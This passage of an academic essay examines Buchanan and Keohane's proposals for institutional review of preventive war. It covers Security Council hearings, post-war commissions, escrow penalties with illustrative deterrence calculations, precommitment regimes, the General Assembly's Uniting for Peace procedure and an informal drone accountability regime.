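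The usual case for banning preventive war is that governments misjudge distant threats and sometimes lie about them. Buchanan thinks better institutions could reduce both problems. He still held this view in 2018, arguing in *Institutionalizing the just war* that the correct moral principles for starting a war can depend on the institutions through which states decide. A flat ban may be the best rule unless somebody checks the attacker's evidence, in which case a looser rule may be better. Steven Lee criticized Buchanan and Keohane's proposal in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005). They replied in *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005) that an appropriate institutional process could make preventive force justifiable, but this moral claim matters only if the process would work in practice.

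### The contract and the case to the Security Council

According to Banta's summary, the scheme would permit force only if the attacker meets the standard just-war criteria and shows that someone is planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights. It would not oblige anyone to use force against such a threat, although Buchanan and Keohane hoped that an obligation might develop later.

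To get authorisation for the war, the attacker would have to make its contract with "a diverse body of states". The contract has to come before the war because a victorious army has little reason to accept an inspection it has not already promised to accept. Without the diversity requirement, almost any attacker could find a few close allies willing to promise it a friendly review.

The state would then present its evidence to the Security Council. Governments that opposed the war would also have to be careful, because the later review would cover their statements too. Buchanan expects this stage to improve deliberation and reduce bluffing. Buchanan and Keohane also point to the World Trade Organization, whose members hesitate to defend their trade practices with legal arguments that other states could later use to justify protectionism. A government that wants to bomb a neighbour's reactor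 would similarly need an argument that it could accept its enemies using. This would restrain a superpower less than a middle power, because few states could use the argument against a superpower.

Lister (2011), in *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, doubts that such a hearing would bring out the evidence. He expects a state considering war to share less than it knows, and he sees no reason to assume a group will reason better than its members. Buchanan had also suggested excluding states with recent records of serious human rights violations. Lister replies that this would exclude nearly every state likely to use the procedure, including the United States.

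Secrecy is the most serious of these problems, because intelligence agencies often have good reasons for it. A photograph can reveal what a satellite can see, and a transcript can identify an informant. But a government with weak evidence can give the same reasons for withholding it, so outsiders can't tell whether a government is protecting its intelligence sources or hiding a weak case. A later review would help if the attacker agreed in advance to open its files after the war.

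If a veto blocked the war, the state could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would hold its own hearing beforehand and review afterwards. Lango (2005), in *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations*, objects that this fallback conflicts with the UN Charter, and Buchanan and Keohane later preferred a precommitment regime. Within the 2004 scheme, though, the fallback gives a permanent member a reason to answer the evidence, because its veto would no longer be final.

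### What the commission would investigate

After the war, an impartial commission would enter the territory under access rights the attacker had granted in the contract. It would ask whether the claims made before the war were true and whether the force was proportionate.

Buchanan and Keohane want the commission to report both on the facts and on whether the attacker's justification was reasonable. The two findings could differ if, for example, a government attacked because its evidence made it 90 percent likely that a weapon existed, and then found nothing. Its belief would have been reasonable even though it was false. Nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Buchanan and Keohane wrote that the United States had arguably shown neither that the weapons existed nor that it had had good reason to believe they did. This suggests that good reasons would count in an attacker's favour.

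A commission could apply either of two rules from accident law, strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, the attacker pays whenever its claim is false. This gives it a strong reason to be sure of its facts, but it pays as much for an honest mistake as for a lie. Under negligence, it pays only if its belief was unreasonable. This is fairer to honest governments, but the commission has to find out what the attacker knew before the war. That evidence is in the attacker's own archives, which the commission can't see just by having access to the conquered territory.

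The scheme is also easiest to apply to invasion, the most destructive kind of preventive war, because an attacker can promise inspectors access much more easily if it will occupy the country. An occupying army can escort them to any building. Israel held no Iraqi territory after its 1981 air raid on Osirak, so a commission would have needed permission from the Iraqi government, which would have had strong reason to hide whatever the bombs had missed.

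Judging proportionality is even harder, because the answer depends on when the commission reports. Banta imagines a version of the 2003 Iraq war in which, as the scheme requires, many states confirm the weapons and the links to terrorists, and the United States commits in advance to a review sanctioned by the UN. He assumes the review would have been favourable, since many analysts rated the conduct of the actual invasion fairly highly. But by one estimate the war caused half a million Iraqi deaths, mostly in its aftermath. A commission that reported in the summer of 2003 would have missed most of them, but waiting until the civil war ended would have left the penalties unsettled for years.

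Banta doubts that the prospect of review would have prevented much of this harm. By a common rule of thumb, stabilising a conquered country takes about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 residents, or about 500,000 for Iraq. The United States never had even 200,000 there. He argues that if it had announced before the war that it planned to send 500,000 soldiers, Iraqis would have concluded that it had come to conquer them. The scheme also contains nothing that would have stopped the occupation authority from disbanding the Iraqi army, which put some 400,000 soldiers out of work.

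This is one imagined case. A commission that reported again after five years would at least give the attacker a reason to plan for the occupation. But penalties prevent recklessness better than they prevent misjudgement. Banta cites the philosopher David Rodin's warning that wars tend to escalate in ways that can make even careful, good-faith forecasts wildly inaccurate.

### Who would pay

If the commission ruled against the attackers, they would owe compensation and lose much of their control over any territory they occupied. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention and related law, an occupying power must keep order and provide food and medical care, among other duties. Buchanan and Keohane would keep those duties in place but severely limit the occupier's power to make decisions. Whoever governed instead would depend on the attackers' army to keep public order.

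Banta reports that if the commission ruled in the attackers' favour, states that had not shared the burden might have to pay for reconstruction or take responsibility for enforcing the peace, because the attackers would have performed a "public service for the world". Buchanan and Keohane compare these states to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to carry arms but are expected to accept equivalent burdens and risks, for example by serving as medics.

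### Collecting the penalties

A state strong enough to wage a preventive war may also be strong enough to refuse to pay what it owes afterwards. To prevent this, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the attacker deposit assets in escrow with a third party before the war and forfeit them if the review goes against it. They cite the 1981 agreements that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. The United States had frozen Iranian assets after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and the agreements put some of that money into an account to pay the awards of a new claims tribunal.

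So even enemies can set up such an account. But the tribunal's account held Iranian money that the United States already controlled. Under the 2004 scheme, the stronger party would have to hand over its own money while it was still free to refuse.

A permanent member could also use its veto after the war to reject the commissioners, suppress their report or block the penalties. But under Article 27 of the Charter, the Council decides procedural matters by nine votes out of fifteen, with no veto. The international lawyer Thomas Franck had suggested using this rule in the 2002 dispute over whether Iraq was in material breach of UN resolutions. Buchanan and Keohane adapt his idea: before the war, the Council would agree to treat votes on the commission's membership, its report and any recommended penalties as procedural.

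The Council would have to settle this before the fighting started. In 1945 the great powers that sponsored the Charter declared that a permanent member could veto the preliminary decision on whether a question is procedural. An attacker with a permanent seat could therefore block the procedural classification if the Council waited. Before the war the attacker still wants the Council's authorisation, so the other members can make their support conditional on its consent to the classification. They lose that leverage if the attacker is willing to act without them.

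These provisions go well beyond the duty to report self-defence under Article 51. Under that article, the state reports on itself, and the Charter sets no criteria for judging the report and no consequences if it is unfavourable. Buchanan and Keohane extend the duty to preventive force, have an impartial body report on the facts and on whether the justification was reasonable, and add penalties for an unfavourable finding. Dinstein observes that few states have filed even the self-written report, which suggests that compliance with a stricter duty may be poor.

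Review also appealed to people who wanted fewer limits on force. Abraham Sofaer, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, called the existing rules on force "neither reasonable nor respected" in a paper for a conference in Rome, collected in Istituto Affari Internazionali's *The United Nations and the New Threats* (2004). He proposed that the Security Council evaluate every use of force and provide some accountability for its consequences.

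### Why a powerful state might sign

Buchanan and Keohane expect powerful states to accept review because they need other governments to believe them. They cite George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only a middling price for either, so owners of good cars stop selling them. A warranty helps because it costs the seller of a good car little and the seller of a bad one a lot.

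A government with secret evidence of a real threat is in much the same position as someone selling a good used car. Others cannot inspect the evidence, and they know that a dishonest government would tell the same story, so they discount what they hear. An honest government can distinguish itself from a dishonest one by agreeing to pay if its claims prove false.

The Iraq war made this need more pressing. In 2005 The American Interest predicted that it would be "close to impossible" to build even an American consensus for another preventive war, and noted that the Bush administration had turned to multilateral negotiation over the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. Yet in June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites without a Security Council mandate. Other governments can withhold the bases, troops and money an invasion needs if they doubt the attacker's case, but an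 air raid needs far less help, so the attacker loses less if they doubt its case.

More general work on American power also gives reason for doubt. In *World Out of Balance*, the political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth recall setting out to show how the main theories of international relations implied strong external constraints on the United States. They found that the theories did not imply such constraints, or that there was little evidence the constraints mattered in the American case.

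### The incentive in numbers

An illustrative calculation shows how strong the penalties would have to be. Suppose a state gains G from striking, after subtracting its own military costs. It believes with probability p that its claim about the threat is true, and if the claim is false, it incurs a penalty F with probability d. Its expected penalty is the chance that it is wrong, times the chance that it is then penalized, times the size of the penalty, or (1 − p) × d × F. A state that cares only about gains and losses strikes if G exceeds its expected penalty.

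Let G be 10 and F be 40. The state strikes whenever its expected penalty is below 10.

| State's belief that its claim is true (p) | Expected penalty if d = 0.5 | Expected penalty if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 2 |
| 30% | 14 | 2.8 |
| 0% | 20 | 4 |

When d is 0.5, the penalty deters any state that thinks its claim is less than 50 percent likely to be true. When d is 0.1, it deters no state, because even one that knows it is lying expects to lose only 4.

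Escrow could make the difference between these two results. Before anyone pays, the commission has to gain access, discover that the claim was false and win the vote in the Council. Suppose the chance of all three happening is 0.5. If the money is already in escrow, collection is automatic and d is 0.5. If the attacker has to send the money itself, and would do so one time in five, d is 0.1.

Even with escrow, a state that thinks its claim is 55 percent likely to be right would strike, and such states would be wrong almost half the time. To deter every claim that the attacker thinks is less than 90 percent likely to be right, with d still at 0.5, the penalty would have to be 200, or twenty times the gain, and it is hard to imagine a government depositing that much.

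The calculation assumes that a strike is worth as much to the state when the threat is imaginary as when it is real. That fits a government that wants an excuse to get rid of a rival. A government that cares only about the threat gains nothing by attacking one that does not exist, so its expected gain is p × G. With the same numbers, it holds back if it thinks its claim is less than about 67 percent likely to be true when d is 0.5, or less than about 29 percent likely when d is 0.1. Weak penalties therefore slightly restrain a government that cares only about the threat, but they do not restrain one that is looking for an excuse.

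### Does review need a world sovereign?

The calculation so far rests on the assumption that the state signed the contract. Banta reports an objection from Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, and Nicholas Rengger, a theorist of international relations. They argue that the scheme would need something close to a world sovereign, because a looser public authority could not bind the states that took part in its deliberations. The objection goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who thought agreements were worth little without a power to enforce them.

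Doyle answered that he relied more on Grotian international law than a Hobbesian would find advisable. In the Grotian tradition, law can bind states that have no ruler above them. Buchanan argues more specifically that states that want to use preventive force need credibility and allies, so they have a strong incentive to submit to review, and that other states would take part to restrain the powerful.

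To extend the illustrative numbers to this dispute, let S be what a state loses in money, allies and trust if it strikes without signing. If S is 4 and d is 0.5, a state that thinks its claim more than 80 percent likely will sign, because it expects penalties of less than 4. Every other state does better by striking outside the scheme, for a net gain of 6. The penalties then deter no state, although they would have deterred many of these states had they signed. If S is 12, a strike outside the scheme brings a net loss, and states that think their claims less than 50 percent likely do not strike.

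So Tuck and Rengger overstate their objection, since the scheme could work without a sovereign if S were high enough. But for Buchanan's scheme to work, acting alone must also harm the state more than the war benefits it. Otherwise the state can always avoid the penalty by refusing the contract. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's approval and bore most of the cost itself, so the consequences of acting alone were evidently not severe enough to deter it.

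A more modest version of Buchanan's reply seems better. Even when S is small, the states that sign are the ones most confident in their evidence, so a refusal to sign suggests that a government doubts its own case. If other governments drew that conclusion and withheld their help, S would rise and the next state would find it harder to refuse. This would require some powerful states to sign first. Governments with good evidence they could never reveal might also refuse, making a refusal harder to interpret.

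Buchanan also argues that his critics are speculating as much as he is when they predict that the scheme would cause too many wars. Some of these critics partly support the scheme. According to Banta, the philosopher Henry Shue thinks it would help break the circle in which rivals fear surprise attack from one another, but wants much more discussion of its likely effects. The philosopher David Luban endorses its multilateral spirit and objects mainly that the institutions it needs do not exist and may not for the foreseeable future.

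But the two sides' guesses do not deserve equal weight, because the present prohibition already restrains some governments. *Institutionalizing the Just War?* criticises Buchanan for reasoning as though states lived in a state of nature and ignoring the existing legal order of equal states. If the scheme let confident states attack lawfully while opportunists kept attacking outside it, there would be more preventive wars than now. Its supporters therefore have to show that review would stop more unjustified wars than authorisation would encourage.

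### Would penalties silence honest doubt?

Buchanan and Keohane want to penalise mistaken opponents because a permanent member can now veto a justified operation for selfish reasons and face no penalty if people die as a result. But a government can accept that a threat may exist and still oppose a war because it thinks the evidence is too weak to justify killing people. If inspectors later find the suspected weapons, that government may still have been right, unlike one that denied the weapons existed.

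A Council member that thinks the attacker's claim is 40 percent likely to be true has good reason to oppose the war. But if mistaken opponents also face a penalty of 40, with a 0.5 chance of having to pay it, the member's expected penalty for opposing is 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 = 8. The attacker has a prize of 10 to weigh against its own risk, while the member may gain nothing by speaking and so has a reason to keep quiet. A poor country without an intelligence service can do little to resolve its doubts. An attacker seeking votes could also use the penalty as a threat.

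A state with doubts might still stop the war by abstaining silently, because authorisation needs nine votes in favour, but the Council would not hear its arguments. Charging every state that stays out of the war would remove the advantage of silence, but it would penalise states that were merely undecided. States would also have to pay for not joining a war that, on Buchanan and Keohane's account, they had no established duty to fight.

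Their comparison with conscientious objectors does not resolve the difficulty. An objector refuses to fight after the government has decided on war, whereas a Council member helps make the decision. Its position is closer to a juror's, and courts do not fine jurors for acquitting someone who later proves guilty.

The penalty would also miss the opponents who do the most damage. If they prevent the war, no commission enters the territory, and the claim remains untested unless the feared harm occurs. A massacre would expose a mistaken veto, but a hidden weapons programme might not be discovered for decades. Most of the opponents penalised would therefore be those who had argued against a war and failed to stop it.

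One remedy would be to penalise false statements of fact but not votes. Another would be to ask each government how likely it thinks the claim is to be true, and to penalise it by the square of its error, known as the Brier score. A government that believes 40 percent and says so has an expected score of 0.24. If it says zero to strengthen its opposition, the expected score rises to 0.40, and if it says 100 percent to please the attacker, it rises to 0.60. An honest answer therefore carries the lowest expected penalty, provided that every member has to answer.

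## Who could authorise force if the Security Council does not?

Under the 2004 scheme, if a permanent member of the Security Council vetoed a state's proposed war, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies. This fallback makes sense only if some body other than the Council can have the right to authorise force. Buchanan and Keohane defended that assumption in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), arguing that the Council is a legitimate institution for deciding on force but has no monopoly on such decisions. In the same article, they dropped the democratic coalition and proposed instead that states consent in advance to intervention on their own territory.

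In 2011 they were concerned with using force to stop massacres and to protect young democracies from coups. They did not extend the argument to preventive war, and some of it doesn't apply there.

### How the Council scores

Buchanan and Keohane want to judge the Council by a standard lower than justice, one that people who disagree about justice could share. Governments disagree too much about global justice for it to be a useful test, and the world needs working institutions before it can become more just. An institution that meets the lower standard has normative legitimacy, which means that others have some reason to follow its rules whatever a particular rule requires, and should generally try to reform it rather than overthrow it.

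Three of their criteria are substantive and concern what the institution does. Three are epistemic and concern how it handles information.

| Criterion | Type | What it asks | Verdict on the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal moral acceptability | Substantive | Does the institution avoid persistent violations of basic human rights? | Generally yes |
| Institutional integrity | Substantive | Does its conduct match its declared goals and procedures? | Mixed |
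| Comparative benefit | Substantive | Does it provide important goods that states could not get without it? | Yes, with serious gaps |
| Reliable information | Epistemic | Does it give states and others what they need to coordinate? | No separate verdict |
| Transparency | Epistemic | Can those entitled to hold it to account see what it does? | Poor |
| Capacity for revision | Epistemic | Can it change its goals, and the terms on which it answers to others? | Better, except for the veto |

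The Council's members negotiate in secret. Buchanan and Keohane accept that this may be necessary, because great powers that bargained in public would play to outside audiences and reach fewer agreements. But the Council also answers to nobody, since the Charter sets no constitutional limits on it, no court can review its decisions, and a permanent member faces few consequences for a veto. Under the 2004 scheme, the Council would still have been the first body to question an attacker about its evidence.

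Comparative benefit is the hardest criterion to judge, since nobody can observe a world without the Council. Wars became less destructive in the second half of the twentieth century, but nuclear weapons and changing attitudes to war could explain that. Buchanan and Keohane rely mainly on studies that found peacekeeping to be effective on balance. These studies are at best indirect evidence of whether the Council makes good decisions on war, because peacekeepers deploy with the host's consent, and the General Assembly rather than the Council sent the first UN peacekeeping force in 1956.

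The lack of a verdict on reliable information matters more for preventive force than for intervention against a massacre. Critics of the Council tend to overlook its advantage in obtaining such information. In early 2003 UN weapons inspectors were working in Iraq under its authority, whereas a coalition that met to authorise a war would depend on whatever its members' intelligence agencies chose to share.

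Buchanan and Keohane judge the Council legitimate but badly flawed. They criticise it mainly for failing to authorise interventions. Its inaction in Rwanda in 1994 contributed to between 500,000 and 800,000 deaths, whereas they know of no Council intervention that led to large-scale abuses.

### Legitimate, but not exclusively

If the Council had *exclusive* legitimacy, nobody else could permissibly decide on intervention without its authorisation. Buchanan and Keohane deny that it has this status, and they argue from four premises:

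1. The Council has sometimes failed to authorise justified interventions against genocide and similar crimes, and there is no evidence that this has changed.
2. It has little prospect of substantial improvement, because it lacks systematic accountability and its permanent members will not give up the veto.
3. If an institution repeatedly fails at one of its main functions, obstructs others who would perform it and is unlikely to improve, others may try to build a better one, provided that the attempt has a reasonable chance of success and an acceptably low risk of doing harm.
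4. At least one alternative to the Council satisfies both of those conditions.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Buchanan and Keohane think the others are plausible on their face, and they spend the rest of the article looking for an institution that would make the fourth true.

Even if they find one, the conclusion only permits states to try to build another institution, not to strike while no such institution exists.

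Two of the premises are also weaker when the force is preventive. The evidence for the Council's failures comes from massacres that everyone could see, whereas no one may ever learn that a refusal to authorise a preventive war was a mistake. The best-known refusal, over Iraq in 2003, counts in the Council's favour, because the states that invaded anyway found none of the weapons stockpiles they had gone to war over.

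An alternative institution would also find preventive claims harder to judge than claims about massacres. Suppose it approves 90 percent of genuine claims and 20 percent of false ones, of either kind. Refugees and satellite pictures make it hard to invent a massacre, so suppose 80 of every 100 claims about massacres are genuine. The institution then approves 72 justified interventions and 4 unjustified ones. If only 20 of every 100 claims about a future attack are genuine, it approves 18 justified wars and 16 unjustified ones, so nearly half of the preventive wars it approves are mistakes.

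### A coalition of democracies

The political scientist John Ikenberry and others proposed a "concert of democracies" that could authorise intervention. Its supporters think that established democracies make better decisions about force because their political cultures and constitutions commit them to human rights, and because their free press, activists and courts expose bad arguments.

In the version that Buchanan and Keohane find most plausible, the coalition could start deliberating only after the Council had failed to act, and would have to warn the Council before authorising force so that the Council could reconsider. The coalition would respond only to massive violations of the most basic rights, such as genocide. Like the 2004 scheme, this version would require advance justification and later review.

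The argument about better information is weak when the case for war rests on secret intelligence, because journalists can't check it. Democracies may also disagree. Britain and Australia joined the invasion of Iraq, while France and Germany opposed it. A vote among democracies might have stopped the war, but it might equally have endorsed it.

Buchanan and Keohane also warn that democratic leaders are likely to discount the harm to foreigners they may bomb, because they answer only to their own voters. These leaders may also use a humanitarian crisis to pursue their own geopolitical interests, sometimes without admitting it to themselves. Advance justification and later review should reduce these risks, which is why Buchanan and Keohane added both to the simpler proposals.

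The political scientist Christian Reus-Smit objects on principle that schemes of this kind revive a hierarchy of states, in which liberal democracies have a licence to use force that other states lack. The draft treaty for the concert of democracies gives his argument some support, because the concert's members would promise not to use force against one another and so exempt themselves from the interventions they authorised.

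Buchanan and Keohane abandoned the idea of the coalition mainly because it would lack sociological legitimacy. China had reacted very negatively to the idea, and they expected China and Russia to find it especially repugnant because it would bypass the Security Council, where both hold a veto. Excluded states might close their airspace to the coalition's aircraft and press their allies to do the same. They might also form alliances against it, or become less willing to cooperate on trade and climate change. Buchanan and Keohane concluded that the coalition's decisions would not improve on the Council's enough to justify these risks.

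That conclusion could change if other governments became less hostile, whereas Reus-Smit's objection would remain even if China and Russia raised no complaint. But the hostility would probably be greater for preventive force. A state that learns of a coalition empowered to attack it over a *future* danger has an obvious reason to arm quickly, and its rearmament would then look like evidence of the danger.

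### Consent in advance

A precommitment regime avoids much of this hostility because the state where the intervention takes place has agreed to it. A democratic government would sign a contract with a group of other democracies, its guarantors, authorising them to intervene on its territory if certain events occurred. The contract would name the guarantors that would act, and would require advance justification and later review. The parties would report the contract to the Security Council and register it with the UN.

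The basic trigger would be a humanitarian emergency that the elected government could no longer control and for which the Council had failed to authorise intervention. The parties could add other triggers, such as a military coup or a violent revolution, but not a revolution in which state repression had driven people to violence. An elected leader's gradual slide into authoritarian rule could never be a trigger, because outsiders would disagree about whether the leader was undermining democracy or practising it.

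A legitimate government could revoke the contract at any time, but officers who had just overthrown that government could not. Buchanan and Keohane explain this by treating the people as the true party to the contract and the elected government as their agent.

The Council could cancel a precommitment contract by a procedural vote of nine members, with no veto, for instance if the protected government stopped holding fair elections or threatened its neighbours. The contract's opponents would therefore have to find nine votes, whereas normally a state seeking a mandate has to find them and avoid a veto. The contract would survive if only seven of the fifteen members withheld their votes. A permanent member that wanted to protect the contract might still try to veto the preliminary decision that the vote was procedural, as it could under the 2004 scheme.

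Buchanan and Keohane thought the idea would be most useful in Africa. The continent had 67 constitutional changes of leadership between 1960 and 2005, and attempted coups followed 21 to 31 percent of them within four years. A new government that did not yet control its army could use a contract to deter its generals. A government that feared a neighbour might invade on a humanitarian pretext could use one to choose its own interveners.

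Signing might also make a government look weak, and the guarantors might not intervene. Buchanan and Keohane admit that a change in alliances or public opinion could lead even a sincere guarantor to break its promise. They want precise triggers partly so that failing to act would do more harm to a guarantor's reputation.

The legal basis is less secure than they suggest. They compare the contract to a defensive alliance such as NATO under Article 51, but a coup by a country's own soldiers is not obviously the "armed attack" that the article requires. Consent is a better basis, since governments often invite foreign troops onto their territory, but it is unclear whether an invitation from years ago still counts when the people who now control the capital reject it.

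Revocability also makes the regime unsuitable for most preventive force. In a coup, the officers who break the constitution are not the government that signed the contract, so the contract can bind them without restricting the government. But when a state fears a neighbour's weapons programme, the government it fears is the one that would have had to sign. If that government can revoke its consent, it will do so before it starts building the weapon. If it can't, the regime loses the respect for sovereignty that made it more acceptable than the democratic coalition.

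There are exceptions. A government could invite outsiders to stop mutineers or terrorists on its own territory from seizing a nuclear weapon. States might also consent irrevocably to secure an agreement they wanted for other reasons, such as one on dangerous AI.

### The General Assembly

States can also turn to an existing body, the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council over who should represent China, so it did not veto the Council's recommendation that states help South Korea. The Soviet delegates then returned and began to veto resolutions on the war. In response, the UN General Assembly (1950) adopted the resolution "Uniting for Peace", which the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, had proposed.

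The procedure starts when a veto prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Most authorities think the threat of a veto is enough. Nine Council members, whose vote cannot be vetoed, or a majority of all UN members can then call an emergency special session of the Assembly within 24 hours. The Assembly may recommend collective measures by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, but it cannot order any state to take them.

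Under the resolution, those measures may include armed force "in the case of a breach of the peace or act of aggression". The resolution lists a threat to the peace among the situations the Assembly may consider, but omits it from the phrase about force. *Uniting for Peace* (Johnson 2014) takes this to mean that the Assembly may not recommend force against a mere threat. That rules out recommending preventive force, because a danger that has not yet produced an attack is at most a threat to the peace.

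Johnson, a former deputy legal counsel of the UN, thinks the Assembly's power is narrower still, and that it can safely recommend force only to support individual or collective self-defence, which is lawful under Article 51 anyway. If a permanent member had vetoed action against Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, for example, the Assembly could have urged states to help Kuwait defend itself. It probably could not recommend an invasion to stop a government from murdering its own citizens. The Assembly has no power to release states from the ban on force in Article 2(4), so a state that followed its recommendation might still be breaking the law.

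The Assembly's practice supports this reading. In 1951 it called on states to lend "every assistance" to the UN action in Korea. In 1981 it urged military aid for the struggle to free Namibia from South African rule and for neighbouring states under South African attack. Johnson regards both as cases of collective self-defence, though aid to the Namibian liberation movement fits that description less easily than aid to states. He finds no clear case in which the Assembly authorised a new war.

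United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) counts eleven emergency special sessions up to August 2024. In several of them, the Assembly called on invaders to withdraw: Britain, France and Israel from Egypt in 1956, the Soviet Union from Hungary that year and from Afghanistan in 1980, and Russia from Ukraine since 2022. A state that launched a preventive war would therefore be more likely to face such a session than to benefit from one.

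This record suggests a different use for the Assembly, which can organise a review after an attack even when the attacker has a veto in the Council. It requested an investigation after the Soviet intervention in Hungary, asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, and called for an international register of the damage Russia had caused in Ukraine. Since its recommendations don't bind states, it can't force a government to admit investigators or pay compensation. But it could publish findings that the attacker would have blocked in the Council.

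A large vote in the Assembly might also give an attack sociological legitimacy without making it legal. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001) said that an overwhelming majority there would give an intervention a high degree of legitimacy and press the Council to reconsider. Neither the High-Level Panel nor the Secretary-General endorsed this. Walzer went further than the report. According to *International justice and the reform of global governance* (Sutch, 2009), he imagined a standing UN force for humanitarian intervention that could act with the approval of either the Council or a very large majority of the Assembly.

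Governments have been wary of asking the General Assembly to authorise force. NATO did not seek the Assembly's approval before bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. Johnson suggests that NATO members may have doubted they could win two-thirds of the votes, and may have worried even more about how other states would use the precedent. Once the Assembly had approved one war, a majority could later approve another against a different target.

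### Regional bodies

Regional organisations have fewer members to persuade and a more direct interest in the outcome. However, Article 53 of the Charter forbids them to take enforcement action without the Council's authorisation, so a permanent member can block them as well.

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) intervened in Liberia and Sierra Leone in the 1990s without waiting for the Security Council to authorise force. Buchanan and Keohane cite these operations as a warning, because the troops failed to deal with civil wars fuelled by the struggle for natural resources, and some units pillaged. A later operation in the Gambia went much better. ECOWAS troops entered the country in January 2017 after President Yahya Jammeh had lost an election and refused to leave office, and Jammeh went into exile. His elected successor had asked for help, much as a precommitment contract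 would require. After the coup in Niger in July 2023, ECOWAS threatened to use force but did not intervene.

The African Union has something close to a precommitment regime. Its founding treaty allows it to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where political violence was spreading. Burundi's government refused to admit the force, and the following month the Union's heads of state decided not to send troops without its consent, even though every member had accepted the intervention rule by joining.

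These organisations were dealing with their own members. When a regional alliance attacks a non-member, as NATO did in 1999, it cannot rely on the target's consent and is in much the same position as a democratic coalition.

### Accountability without authorisation

In the early 2010s the United States carried out nearly all of the world's lethal drone strikes, in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, without seeking a Security Council mandate. Drones often cost less than the alternatives and put no pilot at risk. Buchanan and Keohane feared that these advantages would tempt governments to violate borders, neglect peaceful options and kill civilians without anyone finding out.

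*It's Time for an International Drone Accountability Regime*, a preview in Just Security of a 2015 article, calls a binding treaty among the major powers clearly infeasible. It instead proposes an informal regime modelled on the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement between 34 states to limit the spread of missiles. An assembly of states would discuss complaints, a council of non-governmental organisations such as the Red Cross would press for openness, and an ombudsperson would investigate particular strikes.

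Before a strike, the attacker would get written consent from the state concerned if it could. If that state had collapsed, the attacker would explain publicly why it needed to use force there. It would also publish its criteria for choosing targets and protect drone operators who refused to carry out strikes they believed unlawful. If it struck without clear consent, it would have two weeks to explain publicly why getting consent had been unreasonable. It would then have to keep records of the dead and wounded, and account for any difference between its first estimates and what it learned later.

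The ombudsperson would hear complaints from victims, other states, non-governmental organisations and drone operators, and could start a process to compensate people whom a state had wrongly targeted. Buchanan and Keohane based the post on the official who reviews the UN's list of suspected al-Qaeda associates. The first UN ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, had removed 26 people from the list by 2013. That precedent is encouraging, but the UN controlled the list, whereas a drone ombudsperson would need military secrets from a government that could refuse to share them.

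The regime would be the only one of these arrangements in which nobody outside the attacking state could block an attack:

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who reviews | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council mandate | Nine of the Council's fifteen members, with no veto | No set reviewer | Any permanent member, or seven members that withhold their votes |
| Democratic coalition | Its member states | An independent body that the interveners have promised to admit | Members of the coalition |
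| Precommitment regime | The consenting state in advance, then its guarantors | An independent body, under the contract | Nine Council members with no veto, or the legitimate government by revoking consent |
| Uniting for Peace | Two-thirds of the Assembly's voting members, who can only recommend | Any inquiry the Assembly sets up | Just over a third of the voting members |
| Regional body | Its members, with the Council's authorisation | No set reviewer, though it must keep the Council informed | Any permanent member |
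| Drone regime | The state using the drone | A national supervisory body, other states and the ombudsperson | Nobody |

The penalties are much weaker than in the 2004 proposal. The attacker would deposit no money in escrow, so ignoring the rules would damage only its reputation. Buchanan and Keohane hoped that campaigners in democracies would make that damage serious, and that governments would join because members would sell drones only to one another. That incentive to join is now much weaker because many more countries build their own drones.

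*Targeted Killing* (2015), a response in the same journal, welcomes the proposal but points out that much of the public anger about drones is probably anger about assassination, which does not require a drone. This is a sound criticism of any rule that covers only one weapon, because a government could avoid review by sending a cruise missile or commandos instead, even though it would still be killing someone on equally secret evidence.

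*The Informal Regulation of Drones and the Formal Legal Regulation of War* (2015) examines how an informal regime would interact with the treaties and customary law that already bind states. Buchanan and Keohane say they want better compliance with the laws of war, not exceptions to them. Still, a government that had filed all its reports on time might cite them as proof that an illegal strike was acceptable. Buchanan and Keohane respond more convincingly to the fear that a weak regime would crowd out a strong one, arguing that the states that use drones would reject binding limits anyway.

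*Accountability for Targeted Drone Strikes Against Terrorists?* (2015) is the most hostile of the three, and concludes that the proposal's assumptions destroy its value. One assumption is that large-scale terrorism is an act of war rather than a crime. Buchanan and Keohane defend this by arguing that police often cannot arrest suspects in lawless regions, and that the laws of war are widely accepted while rules for policing differ from country to country. But police may generally use lethal force only against someone who poses an immediate danger to life, whereas soldiers may attack an enemy fighter who is asleep. By choosing the law of war, Buchanan and Keohane make it much easier to justify killing someone for what they might do later.

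## Can a fair procedure justify attacking a state that has not attacked?

A state could follow every rule of the 2004 scheme, present honest evidence and win the vote, and still wrong the country it attacks. Steven Lee makes this objection in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal*. He argues that anyone who defends preventive force must show how a state can be liable to attack when others only expect aggression from it, and that Buchanan and Keohane fail to show this.

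A person is *liable to attack* if he has done something that removes his moral protection against attack. A mugger is liable to a blow from his victim, but a bystander is not, even if the victim can escape only by knocking her down. The victim might sometimes be justified in doing so, but he would still wrong her and owe her something afterwards.

Fabre (2024), in *Military Intervention in Interstate Armed Conflicts*, counts an agent as justified only if the facts warrant the action and the agent has evidence that they do. On that definition, even a perfect hearing before the Security Council can meet only the second condition, because it can improve the evidence about what the target has done without changing the facts.

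### Expected wrongs

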